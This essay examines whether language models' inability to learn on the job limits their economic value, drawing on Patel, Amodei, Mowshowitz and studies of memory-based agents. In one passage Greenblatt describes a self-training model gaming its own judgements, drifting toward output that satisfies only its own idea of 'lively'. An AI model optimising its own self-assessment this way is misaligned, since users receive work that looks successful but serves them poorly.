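# Learning on the job and the prospect of a sudden jump in the value of AI

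## What it means for a model to learn on the job

On-the-job learning means getting better at a job by doing it and receiving feedback, and keeping the improvement. People do this in nearly every occupation, usually without anyone planning it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not. After a company releases a model, everyone uses the same unchanged version until the company releases another. Researchers use the broader term continual learning for any learning that continues and accumulates after a model's release, whatever the method.

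Forecasters of AI's economic effects disagree about this gap. In a 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel blamed it for the trouble firms have getting humanlike work out of models, and predicted "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once developers close it. Whether he is right depends on evidence, but also on what counts as learning and as a discontinuity, and people in the debate use both words loosely.

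### From training to a single session

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them to predict what comes next in a text. The weights start out random. In training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the word that followed, and adjusts the weights so that the model would have given that word a higher probability. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) reports that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

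Developers then adjust the weights for particular purposes by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The maker of the customer-support software that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, for instance, fine-tuned a GPT model on support conversations labelled by outcome, with top performers' chats flagged.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model tries a task many times, a program checks each result (such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is right), and the training software shifts the weights towards whatever led to the successes. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes an industry of suppliers that build simulated environments where models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel before release.

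A model's weights normally stop changing once it is released. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on them, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer. Developers freeze the weights partly because users could otherwise talk a model into bad behaviour, and partly because every new set of weights needs fresh safety tests. Freezing the weights is a choice, though, and some firms do otherwise. The start-up Trajectory, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, lets customers connect an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) to their work applications, collect feedback on its output and retrain it automatically.

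An ordinary session adds text to the model's context window, the limited amount of text and other input that it can process at one time. The model can take into account only what is in this window, such as the user's messages, its own replies and any attached documents. These windows have grown large. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reported in November that Meta's Muse Ember, which the company calls its smallest model, has a window of one million tokens. Within the window, a model can adapt to examples or feedback without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Patel saw both the power and the limit of this when he wrote essays with a model. Its first suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself and told the model so, the next suggestions were good. When the session ended, the model lost its grasp of his style.

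### A first month at the support desk

Suppose Ana is a new support agent at a company that sells software to small businesses. Her job resembles the one that Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed among 5,172 support agents. Her chats last about 40 minutes, much of it spent on diagnosis, and a manager reviews her work with her once a week. On the day she starts, the company also puts a language model on the same kinds of chats.

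In the first week, a customer writes that he can't track his employees' hours on business trips. Ana looks for a fault in the software, and so does the model when it gets the same complaint. Both are mistaken, because the customer has the standard version, which lacks the feature, and he needs an upgrade. The manager corrects each of them.

For the rest of that conversation, the model does as well as Ana. It has the correction in its context window and explains the upgrade well. The next morning, another customer brings the same complaint. Ana asks which version he has, but the model looks for a fault because it has started a new session without yesterday's text in its context window.

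The usual fix is written memory, which means saving notes, summaries or instruction files between sessions and reading them back into the context window. If the manager saves an instruction to ask about the version before troubleshooting time tracking, the model will probably get the next such case right. Transformer likens this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

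In the second week someone complains of a missing payroll report. Nobody has corrected Ana about payroll, but she asks about the version anyway. Whether the model asks depends on whether it retrieves the note about time tracking and whether the note's wording is broad enough to cover payroll. By the third week Ana can tell which customers want an apology before an answer. She can't explain how, so no one has written it down for the model to read.

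Still, Ana's numbers will have changed very little by the end of the month. In the real study, agents without AI help began at about 1.8 resolved chats an hour and reached roughly 2.5 after eight to ten months, a gain of less than 0.1 chats an hour each month. Some of that rise may come from weaker agents leaving, since the industry loses an estimated 60% of its agents a year. The model may well have started above Ana, but without notes it will be no better at the job at the end of the year than it was at the start.

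Ana resolves 1.8 chats an hour, or around 290 in a 160-hour month. If each ran to 2,000 tokens (an assumption, for scale), the month would come to 580,000 tokens and fit easily into Muse Ember's window, so the window's size isn't the obvious obstacle here. A year of chats would be too long, though, and even when the text fits, the model may not use it well.

The company could instead try to put the manager's correction into the model itself through weight updating, which means changing a model's weights based on what happens while it is in use. Ana needed only one correction, but a model might need many. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for each example or attempt. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay in June 2025, thought current systems were less sample-efficient than people, but that the difference was one of degree and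 was already shrinking.

The other hazard is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when someone changes a network's weights to teach it something new. A network stores everything it learns in the same numbers, so training it on time-tracking complaints can damage, say, its command of tax rules. Researchers first saw the effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Developers have to guard against it, but they can reduce the damage by mixing old material in with the new, so Transformer's description of the loss as sudden and complete is too strong as a general rule.

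### Facts, skills and weights

"Continual learning" can refer to keeping facts, to improving at a skill, or to changing the weights, and much confusion comes from sliding between them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, has a notation that helps to pull them apart. It treats a learner as a pair and writes one step of learning as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

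Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system retains outside them (notes, saved procedures), e for the latest experience along with any feedback, and U for whatever process turns experience into changes. With a frozen model, θ stays fixed and only s changes. The equation doesn't guarantee that the system does its job any better afterwards. Finding that out requires measuring performance on later work, so the benchmark arranges its 120 tasks as ladders of five assignments, with later ones drawing on earlier ones.

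A system can have access to every relevant fact and still never improve. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran AI agents through the same 97 simulated bank customer conversations four times. Their comparison agent could search about 700 bank policy documents throughout, but it did no better in the fourth round than in the first, apart from noise.

A second agent had the same frozen weights and the same documents, plus a store of its own notes. After each failure it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote down one rule for next time. Running on Mistral Large, an open model, it solved 9 of the 97 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth. On Claude Sonnet 5 it went from 26 to 48. So a system can gain some kind of skill without any change to its weights. The evidence is limited, because the agent met the same 97 tasks in every round and was given the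 answer after each failure. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test unfamiliar types of task. They also work for The Memory Company, which built the software that stored the notes. The gains were not fully reliable either, since on Mistral Large the agent repeated a success in the following round only 65% of the time.

Changing a model's weights does not necessarily improve it. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them directly, guided by graded practice problems in mathematics. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), one edit changed accuracy by half a point, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance with their own test. Their best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. But continual learning also requires improvements to accumulate, and each session started from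 the original weights, so even the successful edits never built on one another.

Updating a model's weights can also teach it facts that have no evident bearing on skill. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented news events for the years 2030 to 2035, trained open models on them using a method called Synapse, and then asked the models questions about the events. Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of the questions correctly with Synapse and 63.32% with one of the best rival methods, according to Inc. Russia. An ordinary database lookup sometimes still did better on exact figures, such as the wind speed of an imaginary hurricane. The researchers tested recall and inference about events, not how well a model does a job.

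People disagree about which of these counts as learning. For Transformer, learning means updating weights, and on that view the bank agent learned nothing. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues instead that an agent can learn through an evolving memory while the base model stays unchanged, though it too distinguishes retrieving a stored note from learning. An employer has little reason to care whether an improvement is stored in weights or in notes, as long as performance rises and stays up. The term "on-the-job learning" is useful in this sense of lasting improvement, which leaves open whether notes can improve a model as much as experience improves a person.

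It does matter, though, whether the improvement is stored in the worker or in separate notes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages, when the support software stopped offering suggestions, and found that agents who had been using it still performed better than they had before they started, so they had retained some of what they learned. The bank agent would lose its improvement if its notes were deleted. But because the notes are separate from the model, they are easy to share with other models. When Mistral Large was given the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had accumulated, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, well above the 17% it averaged while building up its own notes. This resembles, on a small scale, pooled learning, which means combining what many copies of a model learn in separate jobs so that every copy has it. Ana's colleagues, by contrast, benefit from her lesson about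 software versions only if she tells them about it.

### When a rise in value counts as a jump

Patel's "discontinuity" has to be measured against a baseline, because a technology whose value is already growing will be worth more next year anyway. A jump in value is a rise in the economic value of AI, over about one year, that would have taken several years at the earlier trend. If value has been multiplying by g each year, a jump equal to k years of growth multiplies it by gᵏ in one year.

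If "several" means three, value would have to rise about 2.2-fold within twelve months against a prior trend of 30% growth a year, and eightfold against a trend of doubling every year. A year in which value doubled would come close to a jump in the first case but only match the trend in the second. Faster prior growth makes the claim harder to satisfy, and a forecast of a jump is hard to check without a stated prior trend.

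A sudden jump in what models can do may not show up as a sudden jump in value. If the model at the support desk starts learning from each correction as well as Ana does next January, the company may still have a year left on its outsourcing contract, a security review to finish before it lets software change customer accounts, and customers who insist on a person. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms once it exists, can stretch a sudden advance over many years of ordinary-looking growth. Competition can also hide the advance. If three vendors offer the same ability and undercut each other, buyers keep most of the gain, and vendors' revenue, the easiest measure of value to obtain, barely reflects it.

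AI earnings can also jump without any change in the models' ability. At the firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the share of active agents on the average team with access to the AI software rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021. The pace depended on a fixed budget for licences and on two trainers who had other full-time duties, and the rise required no breakthrough in the model. This was only one firm, and the study doesn't report what the vendor earned, but the same thing could happen across many firms at once if they finished their trials in the same year. A modest gain in accuracy could also be worth a whole salary if it made the model accurate enough for a company to stop paying someone to check its work.

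## The case that models cannot replace workers until they learn

Some people in AI hold that today's systems would change the economy more than the internet did even if all progress stopped. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, disagreed. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which he has loosely defined as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.) Large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models, he argued, because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of them, and not because their managers were old-fashioned. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

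1. Workers are valuable mainly for the context and practice they build up on the job, and less for their raw intelligence.
2. A released model builds up neither.
3. Better prompts, summaries of past sessions and fine-tuning do not make up for this.
4. So a model cannot take over most white-collar jobs, however skilled it is on the day of its release.

Patel doesn't set out the steps himself, but setting them out shows how much his argument depends on the claim about prompts, summaries and fine-tuning. That is also the claim his critics dispute most.

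### What experience adds to a worker

Patel argues that his own editors became very good without a course designed for them, by noticing small things, thinking about what worked for the audience and what excited Patel, and changing how they went about their days. He wants an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a person would. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn this well, in any white-collar job, by 2032.

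Experience clearly matters in a job like that, but "mainly" may be too strong. Among the support agents Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, beginners resolved about 72% as many chats an hour as agents with most of a year's practice. By that crude measure, new agents provided most of an experienced agent's value in their first week.

Other jobs take longer to learn. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to Patel, that many employees don't repay their cost for years. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency, and the residency is unprofitable enough to need a subsidy. Mowshowitz draws a different lesson from this than Patel does, which is that people are also expensive to train and hardly anyone has put comparable effort into fitting a model to one job. Much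 of a doctor's learning also happens before the job starts, so that part is more like a model's training than like learning on the job.

Some of the disagreement is about words. In his reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt observes that people usually count quick learning on the job as part of intelligence, whereas Patel contrasts the two. If Greenblatt is right about usage, "models have the intelligence but can't learn" nearly means that they have only some of the intelligence. That would make Patel's conclusion less surprising, but no weaker.

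### What users can do about a model that forgets

According to Mint's October 2026 opinion column *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, a released model's weights still don't accumulate anything. But saved notes can improve a model's work, as they did for the bank agent, so the argument depends on how far such fixes fall short of what a person learns on the job.

Patel thinks models fall far short of replacing workers, based on his own attempts to use them. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast. He asked models to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him passage by passage. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so they should suit a language model perfectly. He rated the results "5/10". He found that impressive, but he couldn't get the models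 to improve as a new employee would, and he still paid a person to do the transcripts.

This is an honest report from a heavy user, but it is one man's impression of models from mid-2025, and he published no scoring method. More importantly, a score of five doesn't show why the other five points were lost. A model might write dull transcripts because it can't retain his preferences or because it has poor judgement about prose, and only the first would be a failure to learn. Greenblatt thought learning could well be the limiting factor in Patel's case, but guessed that simple fine-tuning, plus a little reinforcement learning, would solve it. He thought nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use feature.

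Patel's best-known illustration compares teaching a model to teaching a child the saxophone. Normally a child learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student will learn to play, however good the instructions become. Patel says this is the only way users can teach a model.

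Mowshowitz doubts even this, because the instructions can run to hundreds of thousands of words, the student can look things up and use tools, and the teacher can send in exactly the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as she likes. A simpler problem with the comparison is that Patel's students are beginners, while a model asked to tidy a transcript has already read an enormous amount of edited prose. It is more like a professional saxophonist who has been handed a page of notes about tonight's band. Such notes are often enough, but they leave out whatever the bandleader can't put into words, just as written instructions would leave out Ana's sense of which customers want an apology first. Patel's comparison therefore applies to some parts of a job much more than to others.

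His other example comes from programming with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which can replace a long session with a summary to free up space in the context window. Patel and the model would work out an improvement that made his code run better, and the tool would summarise the session. The model would then often undo the improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to be even more brittle outside software, where less of the work is text.

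Mowshowitz had run into the same annoyance. He suggested doing what human programmers do and adding a comment to explain why the odd-looking code should stay, though he wasn't sure models would heed it yet. This requires someone to realise at the time that the reason will matter later, whereas people can often recover a reason they never thought to record.

Models also sometimes fail to use information they already have, a problem that even a perfect record of past sessions would not obviously fix. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote his own version of a standard component while building nanochat, a minimal imitation of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the models failed to account for his version and kept trying to put the standard one back, even though they could read his code. Mowshowitz has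 seen the same thing and blames habits from training that a correction fails to overcome.

Fine-tuning is the remaining fix. Patel objects that someone has to build a practice environment for each subtask, which nobody had to do for his editors. He could imagine a model that takes a general remark from him, invents practice problems with checkable answers and trains itself on them, but he thought this sounded very hard. Greenblatt replied that people may do something quite similar when they notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. Greenblatt thinks current models are worse at this because they need more examples to learn and because their judgements of their own work become unreliable once they start optimising for them. For example, a model that rewards itself for "lively" clips may drift towards clips that satisfy only its own idea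 of lively.

Patel's experience therefore shows that the products of mid-2025 didn't learn a podcast's house style with reasonable effort from the user, but it doesn't rule out that some arrangement of frozen models, notes and occasional retraining could learn it.

### The dilemma over built-in skills

Patel's next argument, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), draws on what AI companies were buying rather than on his own experience. They were buying simulated environments where models practise before release. He reasoned that this training is pointless if models will soon teach themselves on the job, since people don't need a special training phase for every program they might use. If models won't soon learn this way, AGI is not imminent. He argued that it therefore makes little sense to expect AGI within a few years and also be excited about this training.

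He quotes Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who sees billions of dollars behind the rising test scores, paid to people with PhDs and medical degrees to write questions and worked answers aimed at exactly the abilities in the tests. This reminds Millidge of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI that relied on specialists' knowledge being programmed in by hand. The need for so much expert effort suggested to him that models still lack the core of learning that an AGI must have, and it moved him "slightly towards longer AI timelines".

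Robots illustrate the point more clearly. A person with very little practice can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. Yet developers still have to go into a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry. Patel infers that robots lack the ability to learn from as little practice as a person needs.

The first half of the dilemma is too strong, though. A company that expected its models to learn Excel on the job in 2029 could still make money until then by selling one already trained to use it. The purchases show that the companies couldn't yet sell a model that learns for itself, but they are weaker evidence of what those companies expect in three or four years.

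Patel also considers a commercial reply, which is that even if every copy of a model could learn Excel on the job, it would be wasteful for each to do so when the developer can build the skill in once. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. As an example, he describes a dinner conversation in which a biologist said her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it.

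Patel objects to the cost. The biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way, so somebody would have to build a training pipeline for macrophages as they appear in that lab, then another for the lab's next small task. He says human workers are valuable because nobody needs to do this for each part of their job. The tasks also change from day to day, even for the same person.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks developers can list all the skills in advance, but a weaker one to the prospect of cheap custom training. Most of the cost Patel describes is engineers' time, and start-ups such as Trajectory are already automating that work. If software could build the macrophage classifier overnight from forty of the biologist's corrections, she would hardly care whether the model had learned the way an assistant does. Whether forty would be enough depends on sample efficiency, which comes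 up repeatedly in this argument.

Others defend the drilling as a first step. They argue that the companies need to build an AI that does AI research extremely well, and that a million copies of it can then work out how to make models learn. Patel compares this to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale and hopes to make up the loss by selling more. He doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching models to make consultants' slides, so the companies' decision to teach this suggests they expect models to keep learning poorly.

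Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, had already answered the first of these points in June. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first and speed up ordinary research, so that advances that feel like 2032's arrive much sooner. He gave human-like learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. This seems a fair reply, since a tool can help researchers try to reproduce a child's abilities without having those abilities itself. The slides are harder to answer, but a company can pursue revenue and a research breakthrough at the same time.

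Another reply under the December essay argues that a developer's whole operation might learn a new job faster than a person, even though no single copy of the model learns anything. One copy might need a thousand times as much data as a person to get good at something. But a developer has tens of thousands of copies at work, and could use them to find where they fail, build environments for those skills, train on them and update every copy. The commenter says this wouldn't work for learning to win a war, because there aren't a thousand different wars to practise in.

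### Tasks that a developer can run a thousand times

Patel built his next argument on that exception. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), he asked why models had improved so much more slowly at using a computer than at coding. RLVR works where a program can check the result, but it is easy to check whether an order went through or a tax return was filed, so checkability can't explain the difference on its own.

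His answer is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. Coding is ideal because the developer can make a thousand copies of a piece of software with a missing feature and set an agent to work on each. Some agents succeed, and because everything else was the same, the training software can identify the choices that led to success and strengthen them. Developers can't do this with Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect a thousand bots and block them. They can build imitations of Slack or Gmail instead, but at the time of writing this took a great deal of labour.

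Patel gives two other causes. Good visual material is scarcer in training data, and video fills the context window quickly. He expects computer use to improve a lot once models can build faithful copies of applications by themselves.

Patel is more pessimistic about models learning to build a business, win court cases, trade at a profit or help a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and developers cannot rerun a campaign with one speech changed to see whether the speech mattered. People can learn this kind of work from a few attempts, but a model that needs thousands cannot get enough of them. Patel estimates that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training, but he does not explain how he got that figure.

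AI companies are betting that they can get round this by having models practise on enough repeatable tasks. A model may then become so good at learning within a session that it could cope with an election without having practised on one. Patel calls this an open empirical question. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short contexts may do worse when they run on long ones, and takes it as a hint that skill at short tasks won't carry over to long ones. He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since it was about the length of text, not the kind of task.

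The point about repetition is sound and explains the uneven progress better than checkability alone, but it is less clear how much ordinary work it covers. Patel's examples include Lyndon Johnson's run for the Senate and the founding of SpaceX, which are not typical office jobs. Most people work on smaller tasks, many of which come in batches. Mowshowitz made this point about tax returns, which Patel had chosen as a test of long, hard-to-check work. Nearly all the steps in a return are common, short and easy to check separately, and a human accountant also sometimes has to ask the client what something means.

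A developer can simulate some of Ana's work at the support desk, such as a chat about time tracking, and run it as often as it likes, much as Tablan and colleagues did with their bank conversations. It is harder to simulate whether a well-judged apology in March stops a customer from cancelling in November, because that happens once, at one company, with many other causes mixed in. Patel's argument against relying on built-in skills is stronger if more of a typical job is like the apology, but he gives no estimate of that share.

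### Others who share the diagnosis

Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* in October 2025, he suggested thinking of an AI agent as an employee or intern and asking why people don't give it the work today. His answer was that agents "just don't work" because they lack intelligence, can't handle enough kinds of input, can't use a computer properly and don't remember what someone tells them. He estimated that fixing these problems would take about a decade, based on some fifteen years of watching predictions in the field succeed and fail.

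This only partly supports Patel. Continual learning is one item on Karpathy's list, and an intern who learned quickly but couldn't operate the computer would still be no use. Greenblatt goes further and thinks most useful tasks are limited by something other than on-the-job learning. He noted in mid-2025 that agents failed to match a programmer given three hours, typically because they were confused or bad at managing a long task. Months of experience would make little difference to anyone in so short a time.

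Yu Su, a professor at Ohio State University, comes closer to Patel's view. *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise* (Su, 2026) distinguishes the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem from reliable skill in one particular place. Two companies may use the same software but configure it differently, and each has what Su calls its own "local physics", the rules about what is possible there and what it means. When scheduling a meeting, for example, someone who knows the company can consider whose time takes priority, what is urgent and which rules can bend, as well as when everyone is free.

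Su also argues that inexperience would make a model inefficient even when it eventually gets the right answer, a point missing from Patel's argument. A clever outsider can try a hundred approaches to a problem at once, while an expert starts with the two or three places where the fault is likely to be. A model that became more intelligent without becoming more experienced would be the "world's smartest novice", able to attempt anything but needing a broad search every time. Su offers a conceptual sketch without measurements, and he has a commercial interest in the diagnosis as chief executive of NeoCognition, a company that works on agents that learn.

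The founders of Engram agree. They say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they want to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that it knows the company like an employee of several years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also agreed with Patel on the podcast, according to Transformer. They are well informed, but several of them have companies that depend on this idea, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent measurements would be.

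### Holding a job and doing valuable work

Patel's reasoning is about whether a model can replace an employee. If its steps hold, a model that can't build up context may do many of an editor's subtasks tolerably well and still be unable to work as the editor. But this doesn't show that the model can't do valuable work, and Patel needs something like that stronger claim to deny that today's systems could transform the economy.

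Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on the podcast that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel replied that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave no calculation, so the number is best read as a statement of how strongly he disagreed. His forecast still allows AI to take over a lot of paid work. He has put the wages of knowledge workers at tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the total is $20 trillion and AI took over jobs that earn a tenth of it, that would be $2 trillion a year, well within his limit.

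Programming already shows that a model can be worth a great deal without learning as an employee does. Su reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 400-fold in under two years, to a pace of $40 billion a year and perhaps $60 billion by the time he spoke, and he credits most of this to coding and related work. The models that customers paid for had fixed weights. In Su's account, software suits such models unusually well because the code, its history and its tests are all written down, which fits Patel's view of other jobs.

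Research mathematics may be another. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Such a proof doesn't require knowing how a particular office works.

Recent models bear out Patel's point that raw skill doesn't always bring usefulness. Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197*, in December 2026, that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but had taken steps back in many kinds of usefulness, and he kept mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one reviewer's opinion, but it also suggests that skill and usefulness differ for reasons besides on-the-job learning, since one frozen model can evidently be more useful than another.

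Firms can also change the job to suit the model. In a reply that Mowshowitz collected, a commentator named Rohit asked whether large economic effects require humanlike labour, or whether companies could reorganise their work around the labour that models do provide. Mowshowitz expects companies to do this over time. But if someone has to stay to supply the context, the company pays a salary as well as paying for the model, and saves less than it would if the model could do the whole job.

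Patel's own podcast seems to use a similar arrangement. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) includes a sponsor's message about an agent called Grok Bot. In the advertisement, when Patel's editor posts a rough cut of an interview, the bot opens the transcript and matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to. An advertisement is poor evidence of how well the bot does this, but even this one describes an editor who still has a job.

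## The case that models can do without it

The claim that models can do without on-the-job learning has a weak form, that AI can be worth a great deal without it, and a strong form, that AI can take over whole jobs without it. People often offer evidence for the weak claim as if it supported the strong one. A tool that does a tenth of everybody's work could earn more than a machine that fully replaces a few people, so large earnings alone are little evidence that AI can take over whole jobs.

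Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that very broad training together with in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He means AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use a computer as people do. He leaned towards this view but said he didn't know this for sure. He was much surer that existing methods would bring in "trillions of dollars of revenue".

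### What training can supply in advance

Amodei accepts that models learn inefficiently in training, where they go through trillions of tokens, far more words than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime. But he thinks comparing this with a person's education is misleading. Evolution has already connected regions of a baby's brain to its senses and muscles, while a model starts with random weights. Training therefore has to provide some of what evolution gives people, and Amodei places it somewhere between evolution and human learning. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

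Inefficient training may also not matter much commercially. Patel laid out this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026 before arguing against it. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so how quickly the model learns within a session matters more. Suppose a model needs a million times as many examples as a person to learn bookkeeping. If a million copies then keep books, the training works out to one person's worth of examples per copy. The argument is much weaker for a skill that only one firm wants, such as spotting macrophages on one lab's slides, because nobody else shares the cost. Broad training can therefore teach the skills common to an occupation, but the model has to learn the rest in its context window.

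This also gives Amodei an answer to Patel's argument that companies wouldn't pay for so many practice environments to build in skills if they expected models to learn on the job. Amodei says that Anthropic doesn't use the environments to cover every skill. He compares them to the text used to train early models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection, mostly fiction as he remembers it, and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from pages across the web and began to generalise. When Amodei gave a model a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it continued the pattern fairly well, although it had never seen that list.

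He expects practice on many kinds of task to work in the same way. If so, a company might buy environments because it wants a model that adapts well within a session, which would resolve the dilemma. Whether models generalise this well is an empirical question. Amodei said that Anthropic already sees skill at checkable tasks carrying over to uncheckable ones, but he gave no figures.

### The argument about the codebase

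Patel again used his video editors as the test case, asking when a model could learn on the job what an editor knows after six months. Amodei described an AI that looks through Patel's earlier interviews, reads what viewers wrote about them, studies past edits, asks Patel and his staff questions, and then does the job. He thought the main obstacle was computer use, although models were improving at it. From memory, he put scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, at about 15% when Anthropic first released its computer-use feature and 65–70% a year and a quarter later.

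Amodei's AI editor would replace six months of practice with a lot of preparation. Patel replied that computer use couldn't be the only obstacle. Choosing clips from a transcript requires only text, and models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of it, yet he hired people because he had no way of helping a model improve. His reply shows that there is another obstacle, but neither that score nor his earlier score of five establishes that the obstacle is a lack of learning.

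Amodei also said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves, and that users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model is unfamiliar with their code or hasn't worked at the company for a year. He concluded that a lack of on-the-job learning isn't what stops coding agents from doing everything from start to finish.

The lack of complaints is some evidence, because programmers complain readily and Amodei has good reason to find out what annoys them. But he sells the product and gave no counts. Users also tend to complain about symptoms. Someone whose agent keeps undoing an improvement will report that, as Patel did, and may never mention learning. Many users also know their company's code well and tell the agent whatever it needs to know. They may do this so automatically that they don't consider it a fault in the agent. The lack of complaints therefore supports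 the weak claim, at least in programming, but we can infer much less from it about how the agent would manage without a knowledgeable person's help.

Patel answered that programming is unusual because the codebase, the full set of files that make up a program, serves as an external memory. He didn't know how many other jobs had anything similar. A model loses what it learns in a session when the session ends, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to amnesia. The codebase helps with this because a fix that an agent works out on Monday stays in the files, where a new session can read it on Tuesday.

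This reply is a good reason not to assume that success in programming will spread to jobs where people write less down. But it also partly supports Amodei, since it implies that a model can manage without its own memory wherever a good enough record exists.

Amodei said that if reading the codebase gives the model everything that a person had to learn on the job, then the model has done in its context window what takes a new employee six months. This is probably his best point. Part of what employers call experience is information, and people need months to absorb it partly because they read slowly and forget. A model doesn't have to acquire that information through practice.

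Reading may still not replace the whole six months. Amodei allowed that the necessary information might not be written down or available. Even a person who read every file on the first morning would probably not match a colleague who had spent a year there, making mistakes, seeing the results, and learning which parts of the program tend to break after a harmless-looking change. Neither Amodei nor Patel tried to estimate how much of the six months is reading and how much is practice. Patel moved on to a study of a separate question, whether AI tools make programmers more productive.

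Ana's support desk suggests that Patel may underrate the records kept in other jobs. If her company stores every chat, a model could read a few hundred before it starts work and find the answer to the time-tracking complaint without the manager's correction. But a chat log often doesn't show whether the customer was satisfied or gave up, whereas a programmer can run tests to see whether a change works. Someone has to label the chats by outcome, as the software maker did in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Without labels, the model could pick up the agents' bad habits along with the good ones.

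Patel returned to a common remark among employers, that new staff weren't much use for a few months and then became extremely valuable. Amodei replied that in-context learning resembles this kind of learning but is "a little weaker and a little short term". He estimated that a person would take days or weeks to read a million tokens, about what the largest context windows then held, which is well short of six months. The strong claim therefore requires either much longer windows or records that condense six months into what matters. Amodei was counting partly on longer windows, which he considered an engineering problem rather than a research one.

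### Taking more trouble with today's models

Mowshowitz thinks Patel gave up too early. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he calls Patel's difficulty with essays a "Skill Issue", gamers' slang for a failure that is the player's fault. Since the model kept losing Patel's style, Mowshowitz would save selected examples, such as Patel's rewritten paragraphs, and put them into the context window at the start of every session. This answers that particular complaint convincingly, because Patel's account shows that a few paragraphs are enough to get the model started.

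For other preferences, Mowshowitz suggests memory features, occasional fine-tuning, or a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains without changing the original ones. He doesn't expect radical changes from these, but he thinks they could handle the kind of preferences Patel wanted a model to learn.

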